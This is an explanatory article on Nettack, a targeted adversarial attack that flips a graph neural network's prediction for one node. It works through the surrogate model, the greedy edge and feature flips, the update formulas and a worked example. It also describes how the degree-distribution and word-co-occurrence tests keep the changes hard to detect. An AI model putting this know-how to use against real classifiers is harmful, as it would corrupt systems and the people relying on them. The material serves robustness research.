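# Nettack and greedy attacks on single graph nodes: the fewest changes that flip a prediction, and when a surrogate model is needed

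## Node classification and what a targeted attack is

Nettack is an algorithm that changes a neural network's prediction for one chosen node of a graph by altering a few of the graph's links or features. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced it and was the first study of such attacks on graphs whose nodes have features. A graph is a set of items (nodes) connected by links (edges), such as papers and their citations, people and their friendships, or proteins and their interactions. A graph neural network labels each node using its own features and those of nearby nodes. This usually helps because linked nodes tend to be similar, which is called homophily. But it also lets someone who controls a few links sometimes change a node's predicted label without changing the node's own features.

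Cora, a citation network that much of this literature uses, contains 2,708 machine learning papers in seven topics, connected by 5,429 citation links. Suppose a paper on learning theory has links to two other theory papers, and a classifier labels it as theory. An attacker adds two citations that connect it to papers on neural networks. The classifier now labels it as neural networks, although the paper's text has not changed.

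The example is invented, but the number of changes is realistic. In *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024) attacked 250 random test papers from Cora and got every one misclassified with a total of 330 edge changes, about 1.3 per paper. Nettack also mostly adds links across topics, as in the example. *Graph Information Bottleneck* (2020), a paper on a more robust way to train these networks, reports that 89% of Nettack's edge changes on Cora were additions, and that at least 98.5% of the added edges joined nodes of different classes.

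### The graph and the network

Two matrices describe the dataset. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Citations in Cora have a direction, but researchers usually ignore it, which makes A symmetric. The feature matrix X has one row per node, and in Cora each row records which of 1,433 words appear in the paper. The pair (A, X) is called an attributed graph.

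In node classification, the labels of a few nodes are known and the task is to predict the rest. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on 20 labelled papers per topic, or 140 papers (about 5%) for Cora. The unlabelled papers are also in the graph during training, with their features and citations but without their labels. This is called transductive learning, and it affects which attacks count as realistic.

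Kipf and Welling's model, the graph convolutional network or GCN, is the standard victim in this field. With two layers it computes

Z = softmax(Â σ(Â X W₁) W₂)

The innermost step multiplies X by the weight matrix W₁, which turns each node's features into a shorter vector. Multiplying by Â then replaces each node's vector with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' vectors. The function σ, usually ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero. Multiplying by the weights W₂ and again by Â gives each node one score per class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. W₁ and W₂ are trained to give the labelled nodes' correct classes as much probability as possible.

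The matrix Â holds the averaging weights. If node u has dᵤ neighbours, then

Âᵤᵥ = 1 / √((dᵤ + 1)(dᵥ + 1))

when u and v share an edge or are the same node, and zero otherwise. The added 1 is a self-loop, a link from each node to itself that keeps its own features in the sum. Dividing by the degrees, the numbers of links, stops the sums from growing with the number of neighbours.

This normalisation helps an attacker because it gives more weight to neighbours with few links. If each neighbour of the theory paper with two links has three links, one round of averaging gives the paper's own vector a weight of 1/3 and each neighbour's vector 1/√12, or about 0.29. When an attacker links the paper to two neural-network papers that had one link each, its own weight falls to 0.20 and each original neighbour's to 0.22, while each new neighbour gets 0.26. Together, the new neighbours outweigh the original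 ones by 0.52 to 0.45 because they have fewer links. Nettack tends to attach its targets to low-degree nodes, and Günnemann, in *Graph Neural Networks*, suggests this normalisation as the reason.

The two rounds of averaging also limit how far away a change can affect the prediction. The first round brings in features from direct neighbours, and the second brings in what those neighbours collected from theirs. With the weights held fixed, a feature three links away has no effect on the prediction. Edge changes can have an effect from slightly further away. If a node two links from the target gains an edge to a more distant node, its degree rises and its own features count for less in the target's prediction, even though the distant node's features never reach the target.

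### Targets, attackers and the budget

The target is the node whose prediction the attacker wants to change. "Targeted" can mislead readers who know the work on images, where it often means forcing one particular wrong answer. Here it refers to the choice of node, and any wrong class will do. (Günnemann prefers "local" for attacks on one node and "global" for attacks on overall accuracy, to avoid this clash.)

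The attacker might not control the target node, so Zügner and colleagues define a separate set of attacker nodes. The attacker can change only the features of these nodes and edges that have one of them at an end. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. In an influencer attack, the attacker nodes are other nodes, and the target's own features and edges stay unchanged. The conference slides by Zügner and colleagues give rewriting your own website and buying followers as examples of a direct attack, and hijacking the accounts of the target's friends as an example of an influencer attack.

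Direct attacks are much stronger than influencer attacks. On Cora-ML, a variant of Cora, GCNs trained on the unchanged graph classified 90% of the target nodes correctly. That share fell to 1% after direct Nettack attacks and to 67% after influencer attacks through five random neighbours.

Changes come in two kinds. Structure changes add or remove edges, and feature changes switch entries of X on or off. The budget Δ caps the total:

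(number of changed feature entries) + (number of changed edges) ≤ Δ

Changing an edge counts as one change, although the edge appears twice in the symmetric matrix A. Nettack's main experiments set Δ to the target's degree plus two, because predictions for nodes with many links are harder to change. The sum weights every change equally, which is a simplification. Günnemann points out that editing a node's attributes may be easy in practice while creating a link is hard. Nettack adds further limits meant to keep the altered graph looking ordinary.

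To measure how close a node is to changing class, researchers use the classification margin:

margin = (probability of the true class) − (highest probability of any other class)

If the network gives the theory paper 0.60 for theory and 0.25 for neural networks, the next most likely class, the margin is 0.35. If an attack shifts these to 0.30 and 0.45, the margin is −0.15 and the paper is misclassified. A negative margin does not prove that an attack worked, because the network may have misclassified the node before the attack. Experiments often use only targets that the model classifies correctly before the attack.

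### Evasion and poisoning

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after the victim model has finished training. The model's weights stay the same, and it makes its prediction from the altered graph. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training, so the model learns its weights from the altered graph.

Most work on attacking image classifiers assumes evasion. Zügner and colleagues argue that evasion is unrealistic for transductive node classification, because the nodes to be classified are already part of the training data, so whoever runs the model would retrain it on the changed graph. Retraining might undo the attack's effect. It also removes the two-hop limit, because a change anywhere in the graph that affects a labelled node's prediction can shift the weights and therefore the predictions for every other node.

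Poisoning is harder to optimise because it is a problem with two levels. Write v for the target and c₀ for its old class. The attacker wants the changed graph (A′, X′), within the budget, that maximises

max over c ≠ c₀ of [ln Z\*(v, c) − ln Z\*(v, c₀)]

where Z\* is the output on (A′, X′) of a network whose weights θ\* minimise the training loss on that same (A′, X′). The outer level chooses a graph and the inner level trains a network on it. The weights depend on the graph, so the attacker cannot score a candidate exactly without training a new model for it.

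A direct attacker on Cora can flip any of 2,707 possible edges at the target, which gives about 3.7 million pairs of flips and about 1.2 quadrillion sets of five. Testing each candidate takes one pass through a trained network under evasion, but a whole training run under poisoning, which in Kipf and Welling's setup meant up to 200 passes over the full graph.

Nettack avoids solving the inner level. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2019), a shorter account of the same work, explains that the attacker trains a simplified stand-in once, on the clean graph, and chooses changes that fool it. The experiments then train real networks on the changed graph to test whether the changes fool them too. So Nettack computes its changes as an evasion attack on the stand-in, and the experiments evaluate them as a poisoning attack on the real networks.

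The damage survives retraining, which may even add to it. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) gave Nettack a budget of one edge and tested it on three citation networks and four kinds of victim model. It caused 27.8% of targets to be misclassified under evasion and 32.5% under poisoning. I am wary of crediting the whole difference to the attack.

The benchmark picked targets that the first trained network had classified correctly, and chose a fifth of them because their margins were thin. A newly trained network can misclassify some of these targets even without an attack. This also happened in Nettack's own experiments, where GCNs trained on the clean Cora-ML graph misclassified 10% of the targets, although the surrogate model had classified them all correctly.

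### What the attacker knows

Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, sort attacks into three levels of knowledge about the victim:

- A white-box attacker has everything, including the trained weights, the graph and the training labels.
- A gray-box attacker has the graph and the training labels but not the weights. This is enough to train a surrogate, a model of the attacker's own that takes the victim's place while the attacker looks for good changes.
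- A black-box attacker has neither weights nor training labels, but can see the graph and may be able to query the victim for its outputs.

The term "black-box" covers attackers with quite different access to the victim model. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) assumes an attacker who inserts new nodes and learns from the victim model's prediction scores. Other black-box attacks use only the graph, without querying the model.

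Jin and colleagues class Nettack as gray-box, while *PEANUT* (2026) lists it among early white-box methods that need the model's parameters and gradients. Gray-box describes the published method better, because Nettack uses the weights of a surrogate model that the attacker trained, not the target model's.

White-box attacks are useful even where no real attacker would have such access. Günnemann argues that a model that withstands an attacker with full information also withstands one with less. This is guaranteed only for the best possible attack, because a particular algorithm may miss an attack that would have worked.

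### Most damage, or fewest changes

Two different problems go under the name of a targeted attack, and Zhang and colleagues set them side by side. The fixed-budget problem is to

minimise the margin, subject to (number of changes) ≤ Δ

and the minimum-budget problem is to

minimise the number of changes, subject to margin < 0.

Nettack was posed as the first kind of problem. The budget is given in advance, and the aim is to push the target as far into a wrong class as that budget allows. The objective uses log-probabilities and has the opposite sign to the formula above, so Nettack maximises it rather than minimising it. Stopping early earns no credit under this objective, so if two edges are enough to flip the theory paper and the budget is four, a fixed-budget attack uses the other two to make the network more confident in the wrong class.

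An exact solver for the fixed-budget problem would also find the fewest changes needed. One could run it for Δ = 1, then 2, then 3, and the first budget that produced a negative margin would be the minimum. Practical attacks are not exact, so when one fails with two changes, some other pair might still have worked. The smallest budget at which such an attack succeeds is therefore only an upper bound on the minimum.

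A budget set in advance can also be too small for one node and larger than another needs. Zhang and colleagues ran two gradient-based attacks on 250 target nodes in Cora, with each target's degree as its budget. The attacks made 779 and 765 edge changes in total, and both left some targets correctly classified. The minimum-budget method Zhang and colleagues proposed flipped all 250 with 330 changes.

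The same distinction applies to Nettack's headline result that around three changes are enough for a misclassification on Cora-ML. Zügner and colleagues averaged the surrogate's loss over all targets, and that average crosses into misclassification at roughly three changes. A quarter of the targets were the nodes with the widest margins, which increase the number of changes needed for the average to cross. Many nodes may flip with fewer changes, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 1.3 changes per node that Zhang and colleagues found.

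## How Nettack chooses each change

Nettack chooses its changes using a simplified surrogate model, where an attacker can compute exactly how any single flip affects the target's scores. It makes the best available flip, rescores all the options on the changed graph, and repeats until the budget runs out.

### The linear surrogate

Zügner and colleagues start from the two-layer GCN and drop the function σ between its layers. What remains is

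softmax(Â Â X W₁ W₂) = softmax(Â² X W)

Without σ, the two rounds of averaging combine into one multiplication by Â², and the two weight matrices combine into a single matrix W with a row for each feature and a column for each class. For Cora, W has 1,433 rows and 7 columns.

The product XW gives each node a score for every class using only that node's features, because each word in a paper adds its row of W to the paper's scores. Multiplying by Â² replaces each node's scores with a weighted sum of the scores of that node and all nodes up to two links away. The result is S, where S(v, c) is the surrogate's score for node v and class c.

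W stays fixed for the whole attack. In the 2018 experiments, Zügner and colleagues trained the surrogate on the labels of 10% of the nodes and used another 10% to decide when to stop training. Software libraries build the same model by turning off parts of an ordinary GCN. The example code in DeepRobust's *Introduction to Graph Attack with Examples* trains a GCN with 16 hidden units, no ReLU and no bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output). Another library, greatx, multiplies the trained layers together to get W. If the surrogate has biases, greatx prints a warning and ignores them. The score is then no longer exact, because a bias in the first layer goes through the second round of averaging, which makes its contribution depend on the edges.

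Softmax drops out as well. The logarithm of the surrogate's probability for class c is

ln Z(v, c) = S(v, c) − ln Σₖ exp S(v, k)

where k runs over all classes. The last term is the same whichever class c is, so it cancels when one class's log-probability is subtracted from another's. The attacker's objective therefore reduces to the surrogate loss:

surrogate loss = max over c ≠ c₀ of [S(v, c) − S(v, c₀)]

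As before, c₀ is the target's old class, which can be its true label or the model's original prediction. A positive loss means the surrogate now gives another class a higher probability than c₀. The loss is on a natural-log scale, so a loss of −1 means c₀ is about 2.7 times as probable as the next most probable class.

Replacing the network with this surrogate removes the inner training problem, but finding the best set of flips still requires searching a huge number of combinations. Zügner and colleagues judge an exact solution intractable and use a greedy search instead.

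### The loop

The published algorithm amounts to this:

```
train the surrogate on the clean graph to get W
while fewer than Δ entries differ from the clean graph:
    list every edge flip that the rules allow
    e = the flip on that list with the highest loss after flipping
    list every feature flip that the rules allow
    f = the flip on that list with the highest loss after flipping
    if e gives a higher loss than f:
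        flip e
    else:
        flip f
return the changed graph
```

A flip must involve an attacker node and pass two tests, one on the graph's degrees and one on which words occur together. An edge flip adds a missing edge or removes an existing one. Nettack can compare edge flips and feature flips directly because it scores both by the surrogate loss after the flip.

For a direct attack on Cora, each round scores up to 2,707 edge flips and 1,433 feature flips, for a total of about 20,700 scores over five rounds. An exhaustive search would have to test 1.2 quadrillion sets of five edges. But Nettack doesn't look ahead, so it never chooses a weak flip to make a strong one possible later.

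The loop also doesn't check for success, so it uses the whole budget even when an early change has already flipped the surrogate's prediction.

Implementations differ in ways that affect comparisons. By default, greatx changes only edges and sets the budget to the target's degree, whereas the 2018 experiments used the degree plus two. (Its scores also have the opposite sign, so its code picks the minimum.) The published influencer attack picks attacker nodes at random from the target's neighbours, but greatx ranks the neighbours by how far the target's margin would fall if it lost each one, and takes the top five. When the target has fewer than five neighbours, greatx can fill the gap with nodes from elsewhere in the graph.

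### A worked example

In an example graph of ten nodes, the target v has two neighbours, a and b, which have no other links. The remaining nodes are a linked pair, x and y, and a hub h with four leaves that link only to h. There are two classes, so the rival class is always the same.

Each node's class-score difference is its score for the new class minus its score for the old class, computed from its own features. In this example, the difference is −1 for v, a and b, and +2 for the other seven nodes. The surrogate loss is the sum of these differences weighted by the target's row of Â², so the features affect the loss only through the differences.

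Each weight has a simple form. Let s(k) be the number of neighbours of node k plus one, for the self-loop, and write P for Â². The weight of node u in the target's score is

P(v, u) = [sum of 1/s(k) over all middle nodes k] / √(s(v) · s(u))

A middle node is a node reached after the first step of a two-step route from v to u, where each step follows a link or stays in place. On the clean graph, s(v) is 3, and s(a) and s(b) are both 2. A route from v back to v can have v, a or b as its middle node, so the weight of v is (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3, or 0.4444. A route from v to a can have v or a as its middle node, so the weight of a is (1/3 + 1/2)/√6, or 0.3402. Node b has the same weight as a. All three nodes have a difference of −1, so the loss is −(0.4444 + 0.3402 + 0.3402), or −1.125. The surrogate therefore gives the old class about three times the probability of the new one.

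A direct attacker who changes only edges has nine possible flips:

- Deleting v–a lowers s(v) to 2. Both v and b then have weight 0.5, and the loss is −1.000. Every node that still counts favours the old class, so the small gain comes entirely from the rescaling. Deleting v–b has the same effect.
- Adding v–x raises s(v) to 4 and s(x) to 3. The weights become 0.396 for v, 0.265 each for a and b, 0.168 for x and 0.118 for y. The loss is −0.926 + 2 × 0.286, or −0.354. Adding v–y gives the same figure.
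- Adding v–h raises s(v) to 4 and s(h) to 6. The weights are 0.354 for v, 0.265 each for a and b, 0.085 for h and 0.059 for each leaf, and the loss is −0.243.
- Adding a link from v to one of the four leaves gives −0.440.

No single flip at v makes the loss positive. Greedy search takes v–h, the best of the nine, and scores everything again.

| Flip at v | Loss if made first | Loss if made after v–h |
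| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete v–a or v–b | −1.000 | +0.106 |
| Add a link to a leaf of h | −0.440 | +0.151 |
| Add v–x or v–y | −0.354 | +0.259 |
| Add v–h | −0.243 | (already made) |

The second choice is v–x, and the loss reaches +0.259. The new class is now about 1.3 times as probable as the old one, so two added edges have flipped the label. These are the weights at each stage:

| Node | Clean graph | After v–h | After v–h and v–x |
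| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v | 0.444 | 0.354 | 0.340 |
| a and b together | 0.680 | 0.530 | 0.443 |
| h | 0 | 0.085 | 0.067 |
| Four leaves together | 0 | 0.236 | 0.211 |
| x | 0 | 0 | 0.138 |
| y | 0 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Surrogate loss | −1.125 | −0.243 | +0.259 |

The hub h wins the first round mainly because linking v to it also brings in four leaves, while linking v to x would bring in only y. The normalisation favours neighbours with few links, so h itself gets less weight than x would (0.085 against 0.168), but the new-class nodes get a total weight of 0.321 through h and 0.286 through x. The high degree of h also leaves v with less weight on itself, because the route from v to h and back counts for only 1/6 before scaling, while the route through x would count for 1/3.

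Nettack has to recompute the scores in each round because each flip can change the effect of the others. On the clean graph, flipping v–h alone raises the loss by 0.882 and flipping v–x alone raises it by 0.771, but flipping both raises it by 1.384, less than the sum of 1.653. Deleting v–a raises the loss by 0.125 on the clean graph and by 0.349 once v is linked to h, because it then removes an old-class neighbour that is competing with new-class ones. An attacker who ranked all the flips once and took the top few would be using the wrong scores from the second flip on.

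In this graph, greedy search does as well as checking every pair of flips, since none of the 36 pairs formed from the nine flips beats +0.259. The algorithm doesn't guarantee this in general. The greatx software would consider fewer flips here because it excludes deletions that leave a node without any links, which rules out deleting v–a or v–b.

The same graph shows why influencer attacks are weaker. Suppose the attacker controls a, cannot touch v, and adds a–x. Node x is now two links from v, so its features reach v, but those of y, one link further out, do not. The loss moves only to −0.729. Linking a to the hub is worse for the attacker, at −0.794, because the leaves are out of range and the hub's weight is small. Adding two influencer edges, a–x and b–y, still leaves the loss negative, at −0.333.

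### Updating Â² after a flip

For each candidate edge, Nettack computes the new entries of Â² from the old ones, using a fixed number of operations per entry (Theorem 5.1 of Zügner and colleagues). Recomputing Â² from scratch each time would be far too slow on a real graph.

Suppose that the candidate flip is the edge between nodes m and n. Let a(i, j) be 1 if nodes i and j share an edge and 0 otherwise. Let ã(i, j) be the same except that ã(i, i) is 1, for the self-loop. A prime marks a value after the flip. Then:

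```
P′(v,u) = 1/√(s′(v)·s′(u)) × [ √(s(v)·s(u)) · P(v,u)
            − ã(v,u)/s(v)         + ã′(v,u)/s′(v)
            − a(v,u)/s(u)         + a′(v,u)/s′(u)
            − a(v,m)·a(m,u)/s(m)  + a′(v,m)·a′(m,u)/s′(m)
            − a(v,n)·a(n,u)/s(n)  + a′(v,n)·a′(n,u)/s′(n) ]
```

The formula starts with the sum over middle nodes from the worked example and updates only the terms that a flip can change.

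The first term in the bracket multiplies the old entry by √(s(v)·s(u)), which undoes the old normalisation and recovers the sum of 1/s(k) over the middle nodes.

The second line covers the route with v as the middle node, which stays at v and then steps to u. It subtracts the old contribution, 1/s(v) if the route existed, and adds the new one. The third line does the same with u as the middle node. It uses a instead of ã so that, when u and v are the same node, the route that stays in place twice counts only once.

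The last two lines cover routes through m and through n, the only other middle nodes whose contributions can change. Any other middle node k keeps all its links and its degree, so its contribution of 1/s(k) needs no update. If m is v, as in a direct attack, the line for m is zero because a(v, v) is zero, and the second line already covers v.

The factor in front divides by the new √(s′(v)·s′(u)), which puts the normalisation back with the new degrees.

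We can check this by adding the edge v–x to the toy graph. For a, multiplying the old weight of 0.3402 by √6 recovers the old sum, 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6. The flip replaces 1/3 with 1/4 because v now has three neighbours, so the new sum is 3/4, and dividing by √8 gives a new weight of 0.265. For y, the old entry is zero. The only new route runs through x and contributes 1/3, and dividing by √8 gives 0.118. Both results agree with the weights listed earlier.

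The attacker needs only the target's row of Â² to score the candidate, because the loss depends only on the target's prediction. Most entries in that row are zero because most nodes are more than two links away. greatx updates the entries for the target's two-hop neighbourhood, for m and n, and for the neighbours of m and n, which a new link can bring within two links of the target. It then multiplies the updated row by XW to get the target's class scores, and subtracts one score from another to get the loss. XW doesn't change when only edges change, so greatx stores it and recomputes it when a round flips a feature.

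The code finds the strongest rival class separately for each candidate edge. If one edge shifts the theory paper's prediction towards neural networks and another shifts it towards probabilistic methods, the code scores each edge on the class it helps.

These scores are exact only for the surrogate. The victim model keeps the nonlinearity σ and has its own weights, so the same flip can change its prediction by a different amount.

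### Scoring feature changes

Feature changes are simpler because they leave Â² alone. Once the rival class c is fixed, the loss is a weighted sum of the entries of X, and the weight of feature i at node u is

g(u, i) = P(v, u) × [W(i, c) − W(i, c₀)]

This is also the gradient of the loss with respect to that entry, the rate at which the loss changes as the entry changes. Because the loss is linear, the rate is the same for a full flip between 0 and 1 as for a very small change. Adding a word changes the loss by exactly g(u, i), and removing it changes the loss by exactly −g(u, i). The useful flips add words with a positive g or remove words with a negative g, and the best of these is the allowed one with the largest absolute value of g.

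For edges, however, the gradient can differ greatly from the effect of a full flip, because each entry of Â² contains products of adjacency entries divided by degrees that themselves depend on the edges. Nettack therefore uses a gradient for features and evaluates the actual flip for edges. Ngo and colleagues call Nettack a gradient-based attack, which is accurate only for its feature changes.

The score for a feature flip is exact only if the strongest wrong class stays the same. Nettack fixes this class, c, before the flip. If the flip makes a different wrong class the strongest, the true loss is higher than the score, because the loss takes the maximum over all wrong classes. The score can therefore underestimate the loss after a feature flip but never overestimate it.

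The formula separates the choice of node from the choice of word. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, build an attack on this factorisation. P(v, u) depends only on the graph and measures how strongly node u influences the target. The bracket depends only on the weights and measures how far a word favours the new class over the old. A direct attack always edits v itself, so P(v, v) scales every word equally and W alone determines the ranking of words. An influencer attack has to weigh both factors, because a word that strongly favours the new class may have less effect in a node with little influence on v than a weaker word in a more influential node.

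On the toy graph, P(v, v) is 0.444. Adding a word that favours the new class by 1.0 therefore raises the loss by 0.444 if the word is added to v, and by 0.340 if it is added to a. After the two edge additions, P(v, v) falls to 0.340 because each new neighbour reduces the weight on the target's own text. Since an edge flip can change the score of every feature flip, the loop rescores both kinds in each round.

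If the attacker changes only features, the best attack on the surrogate can be found exactly. With the graph and the rival class fixed, the gains from separate flips add, so the best set of Δ flips is the Δ flips with the largest gains. The attacker repeats this for each rival class, six times on Cora, and keeps the best result. The result is still optimal under Nettack's test for suspicious words, because the test compares each added word with the node's original words and ignores the other additions.

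Mafi and colleagues attacked 40 correctly classified test nodes on Cora by changing only features. Flipping one feature of the target succeeded in 8.0% of cases with Nettack and in 13.0% with their own attack, SepAttack. Both attacks use the same linear objective, and Nettack's ranking is already optimal for that objective when the attack flips a single feature of the target. The difference therefore probably comes from something other than better search, such as the words each attack allowed or the model that supplied its weights.

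### Running time

Zügner and colleagues give the running time as

O(Δ · |𝒜| · (N · th + D))

The O means that the number of operations grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets. The symbols are:

- Δ is the budget, and so the number of rounds.
- |𝒜| is the number of attacker nodes, which is 1 in a direct attack and 5 in the published influencer attack. (𝒜 is the set of attacker nodes and has nothing to do with the adjacency matrix A.)
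- N is the number of nodes in the graph, because each attacker node has at most that many possible edges to flip.
- th is the size of the target's two-hop neighbourhood, and so roughly the number of entries of Â² to update for each candidate edge.
- D is the number of features. Each attacker node has D possible feature flips, and each takes constant time to score.

The neighbourhood changes as the attack adds links. In the toy graph it starts with three nodes (v, a and b), grows to eight when v links to the hub, and then grows to all ten. On a real network, one link to a very popular node can bring hundreds of others into range and slow down every later round.

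The formula leaves out the time needed to train the surrogate, which the attacker trains once per graph and can reuse for many targets. It also leaves out the time for the degree and word tests, because each test takes constant time per candidate.

Zügner and colleagues measured running times that fit the formula, growing linearly with the numbers of structure changes and influencer nodes. Their implementation scored candidate edges one at a time, but the scores within a round don't depend on each other, so they would be easy to compute in parallel. For feature flips alone on Cora, Mafi and colleagues measured about 0.35 seconds per target in a direct attack and 0.41 in an influencer attack. IG-Attack, which averages gradients over several steps, took 154 seconds per target.

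Nettack takes longer on larger graphs because the factor N · th grows both with the number of nodes, which adds candidate edges, and with density, which enlarges neighbourhoods. Ngo and colleagues tried seven attacks on OGB-arXiv, a network of 169,343 nodes and about 1.2 million edges, with a limit of 120 hours of computing. Only three finished the full evaluation, and Nettack was not among them. The limit also covered tuning models, so the result does not measure Nettack's own speed. It does show that a running time linear in N can still be too long when N is around 60 times that of Cora and an evaluation has to repeat the attack for many targets, data splits and budgets.

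### Results on the surrogate

Before testing any real network, Zügner and colleagues measured how fast the surrogate loss rises on Cora-ML as the attack makes up to 100 changes. They compared three versions of Nettack that changed edges only, features only, or both. They attacked 40 nodes in each of five random splits of the data.

The version that could change both edges and features was the strongest, and the main figure of around three changes comes from it. Its first change is at least as good as that of either restricted version, because it picks from both lists. Greedy search does not guarantee this for later changes, so the combined version's lead over the whole curve is an empirical finding.

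Structure changes raised the loss more than feature changes did, which the formulas may explain. A feature flip changes one word in one paper, and its effect is that word's weight scaled down by P(v, u). An added edge brings in all the words of the new neighbour and its neighbours, and takes weight away from the nodes that supported the old class. In the toy graph, adding the edge v–h raises the loss by 0.882. Matching that with one word at v would take a word that favours the new class by 1.98, about twice v's whole class-score difference.

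Tests on ordinary GCNs also suggest that changing edges works better than changing features. Mafi and colleagues found that when Nettack changed only features, its success rate on Cora rose from 8.0% with one flip to only 19.5% with five. On CiteSeer, another citation network, the rate rose from 5.5% to 10.5%. In evasion tests by Ngo and colleagues, Nettack fooled a GCN on 29.6% of targets in Cora with a single edge change. One edge change therefore did better than five word changes, though the exact ratio means little because the two groups chose their targets differently. A poor choice of words does not seem to explain the weak feature results, since Nettack was still the strongest attack on homophilous graphs when Ngo and colleagues repeated their comparison with feature changes.

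Zügner and colleagues also ran an attack that links the target to randomly chosen nodes of other classes. It performed far worse than Nettack on the surrogate. The choice of node matters because nodes of other classes differ in how strongly their words indicate the new class, how many links they have, and which nodes they link to.

Influencer attacks also pushed the average loss above zero but needed more changes than direct attacks. This matches the toy graph, where the best single edge change moved the loss by 0.396 at a neighbour and 0.882 at the target.

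## Limits that keep the changes inconspicuous

For images, a cap on how much each pixel may change defines a small change fairly well, because anyone can compare the two pictures. Nobody can check a graph of thousands of nodes by eye, and an edge can't change by a tiny amount. A few edge flips can also change the target node's neighborhood drastically. The average paper in Cora has about four links, so a limit of the node's degree plus two flips is enough to delete all four and add two new ones.

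Zügner and colleagues therefore add two tests to the budget. An edge flip must leave the graph's degree distribution almost unchanged, and an added word must fit with the words already in the paper.

### The degree test

Zügner and colleagues chose the degree distribution because they consider it the most prominent feature of a graph's structure, and very different distributions make two networks easy to tell apart. In many real networks, the degree distribution roughly follows a power law, where the share of nodes with d links is proportional to d^(−α). The test estimates the exponent α before and after the changes and checks whether one shared exponent fits both graphs about as well as two separate ones.

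If n nodes have at least d_min links, the estimate is

α ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln(dᵢ / (d_min − ½))

where the sum runs over those n nodes. The formula comes from *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), which derives it as an approximation for large d_min. The next step is a log-likelihood, which measures how well the fitted power law explains the degrees:

l = n ln α + n α ln d_min − (α + 1) Σ ln dᵢ

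Nettack takes this formula and the test from Bessi (2015), *Two samples test for discrete power-law distributions*. Both papers print a plus sign before the last term, but the likelihood that Bessi starts from requires a minus.

The test computes l for the original degrees, the altered degrees and the two lists pooled together:

Λ = 2 × [l(original) + l(altered) − l(pooled)]

Λ is zero for identical graphs and grows as the exponents move apart. Nettack accepts a flip only if Λ stays below about 0.004.

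That threshold comes from an unusually high p-value. If two large, independent samples come from the same power law, Λ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A conventional test, with a p-value of 0.05, flags a pair of samples when Λ exceeds 3.84, which raises a false alarm for one such pair in twenty. Zügner and colleagues argue that someone looking for tampering would worry more about missing a manipulated graph than about false alarms. They can't easily compute the chance of a miss, but it generally falls as the chance of a false alarm rises, so they set the p-value to 0.95, which means the test would flag 95% of pairs that do come from the same power law.

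This limit is less strict than it sounds because the altered graph is a copy of the original with a few edges changed, not an independent sample. Nearly all the degrees therefore match, and Λ starts at zero.

Theorem 5.2 of Zügner and colleagues makes the test fast enough to run on every candidate edge. The test needs only two totals, the count n and the sum R = Σ ln dᵢ, and a flip changes the degrees of just two nodes. The update amounts to this:

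```
for each end of the flipped edge, with old degree d and new degree d′:
    if d ≥ d_min:    subtract 1 from n and ln d from R
    if d′ ≥ d_min:   add 1 to n and ln d′ to R
α′ = 1 + n / (R − n · ln(d_min − ½))
```

The algorithm computes the new log-likelihood from the new n, R and α′. For the pooled list, it adds the original graph's n and R to the new ones.

Suppose d_min is 2, α is 2, and 2,000 nodes have at least two links. The target has three links, and the attacker connects it to nodes that had two links each. The first new edge raises R by ln(4/3) + ln(3/2), or 0.69, and Λ becomes 0.00016. After five edges, R has risen by 3.01 and Λ is 0.0030. A sixth edge would raise Λ to 0.0041 and fail the test, but the budget for a target with three links is five edges, so the whole attack passes.

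Λ grows roughly with the square of the shift, so the conventional cut-off of 3.84 would allow a shift about 30 times as large. The attacker can also make shifts in α cancel. A node with one link is below d_min and is left out of the sample. A second link brings it into the sample with a below-average degree, which pushes α up, while the target's own growing degree pushes α down. A mix of one-link and two-link neighbours can therefore keep Λ close to zero.

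### The word test

Removing a word is always allowed, because it creates no new combination of words. For additions, Zügner and colleagues build a second graph in which the nodes are words, with a link between any two words that appear together in some paper of the original dataset. Picture choosing one of the paper's words at random and then stepping to a random word linked to it. The probability of landing on a candidate word i is

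p(i) = (1/|S|) × [sum of 1/dⱼ over the words j in S that are linked to i]

where S is the set of words originally in the paper and dⱼ is the number of words linked to j. The candidate passes if p(i) is more than half of the highest possible value, which a word linked to everything in S would reach.

Suppose a paper has three words, which are linked to 10, 20 and 100 other words. The highest possible score is (0.1 + 0.05 + 0.01)/3, or 0.053, and a candidate word needs more than half of that, 0.027. A candidate linked only to the first word scores 0.033 and passes. A candidate linked to the other two scores 0.020 and fails, although it has appeared with more of the paper's words. Words that appear with almost every other word add little to the score, so a candidate has to be linked to the paper's more distinctive words. The test uses only the original data, so Nettack can compute the permitted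 words once, before the attack starts.

On Cora-ML, the test changed which words Nettack used. In papers on neural networks, the words it used most often with the test included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference", which had occurred 25, 28 and 27 times in that class. Without the test, they included "david", which had never occurred in that class. In papers on probabilistic models, Nettack without the test used "chemical" and "robots", which had also never occurred in that class. Zügner and colleagues argue that a reader would easily notice such words.

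The test doesn't check how common a word is within the class, though. "Reported" had occurred only once in papers on probabilistic models, but it was still among the ten words the attack used most in that class with the test on.

### What the limits cost the attack

The limits weaken the attack very little. Zügner and colleagues compared Nettack with an unrestricted version, Nettack-U, and the restricted attack still made the surrogate misclassify. Without the limits, the degree test's statistic, Λ, kept rising as the changes accumulated, so the test does affect which edges Nettack picks.

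In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019), Zügner and Günnemann found the same with another attack, Metattack, which poisons the graph to lower a model's accuracy on all nodes. Enforcing the degree test did not significantly reduce the damage to a GCN on CiteSeer. They concluded that attackers should always obey this limit, since the changes are harder to notice and the attack still works.

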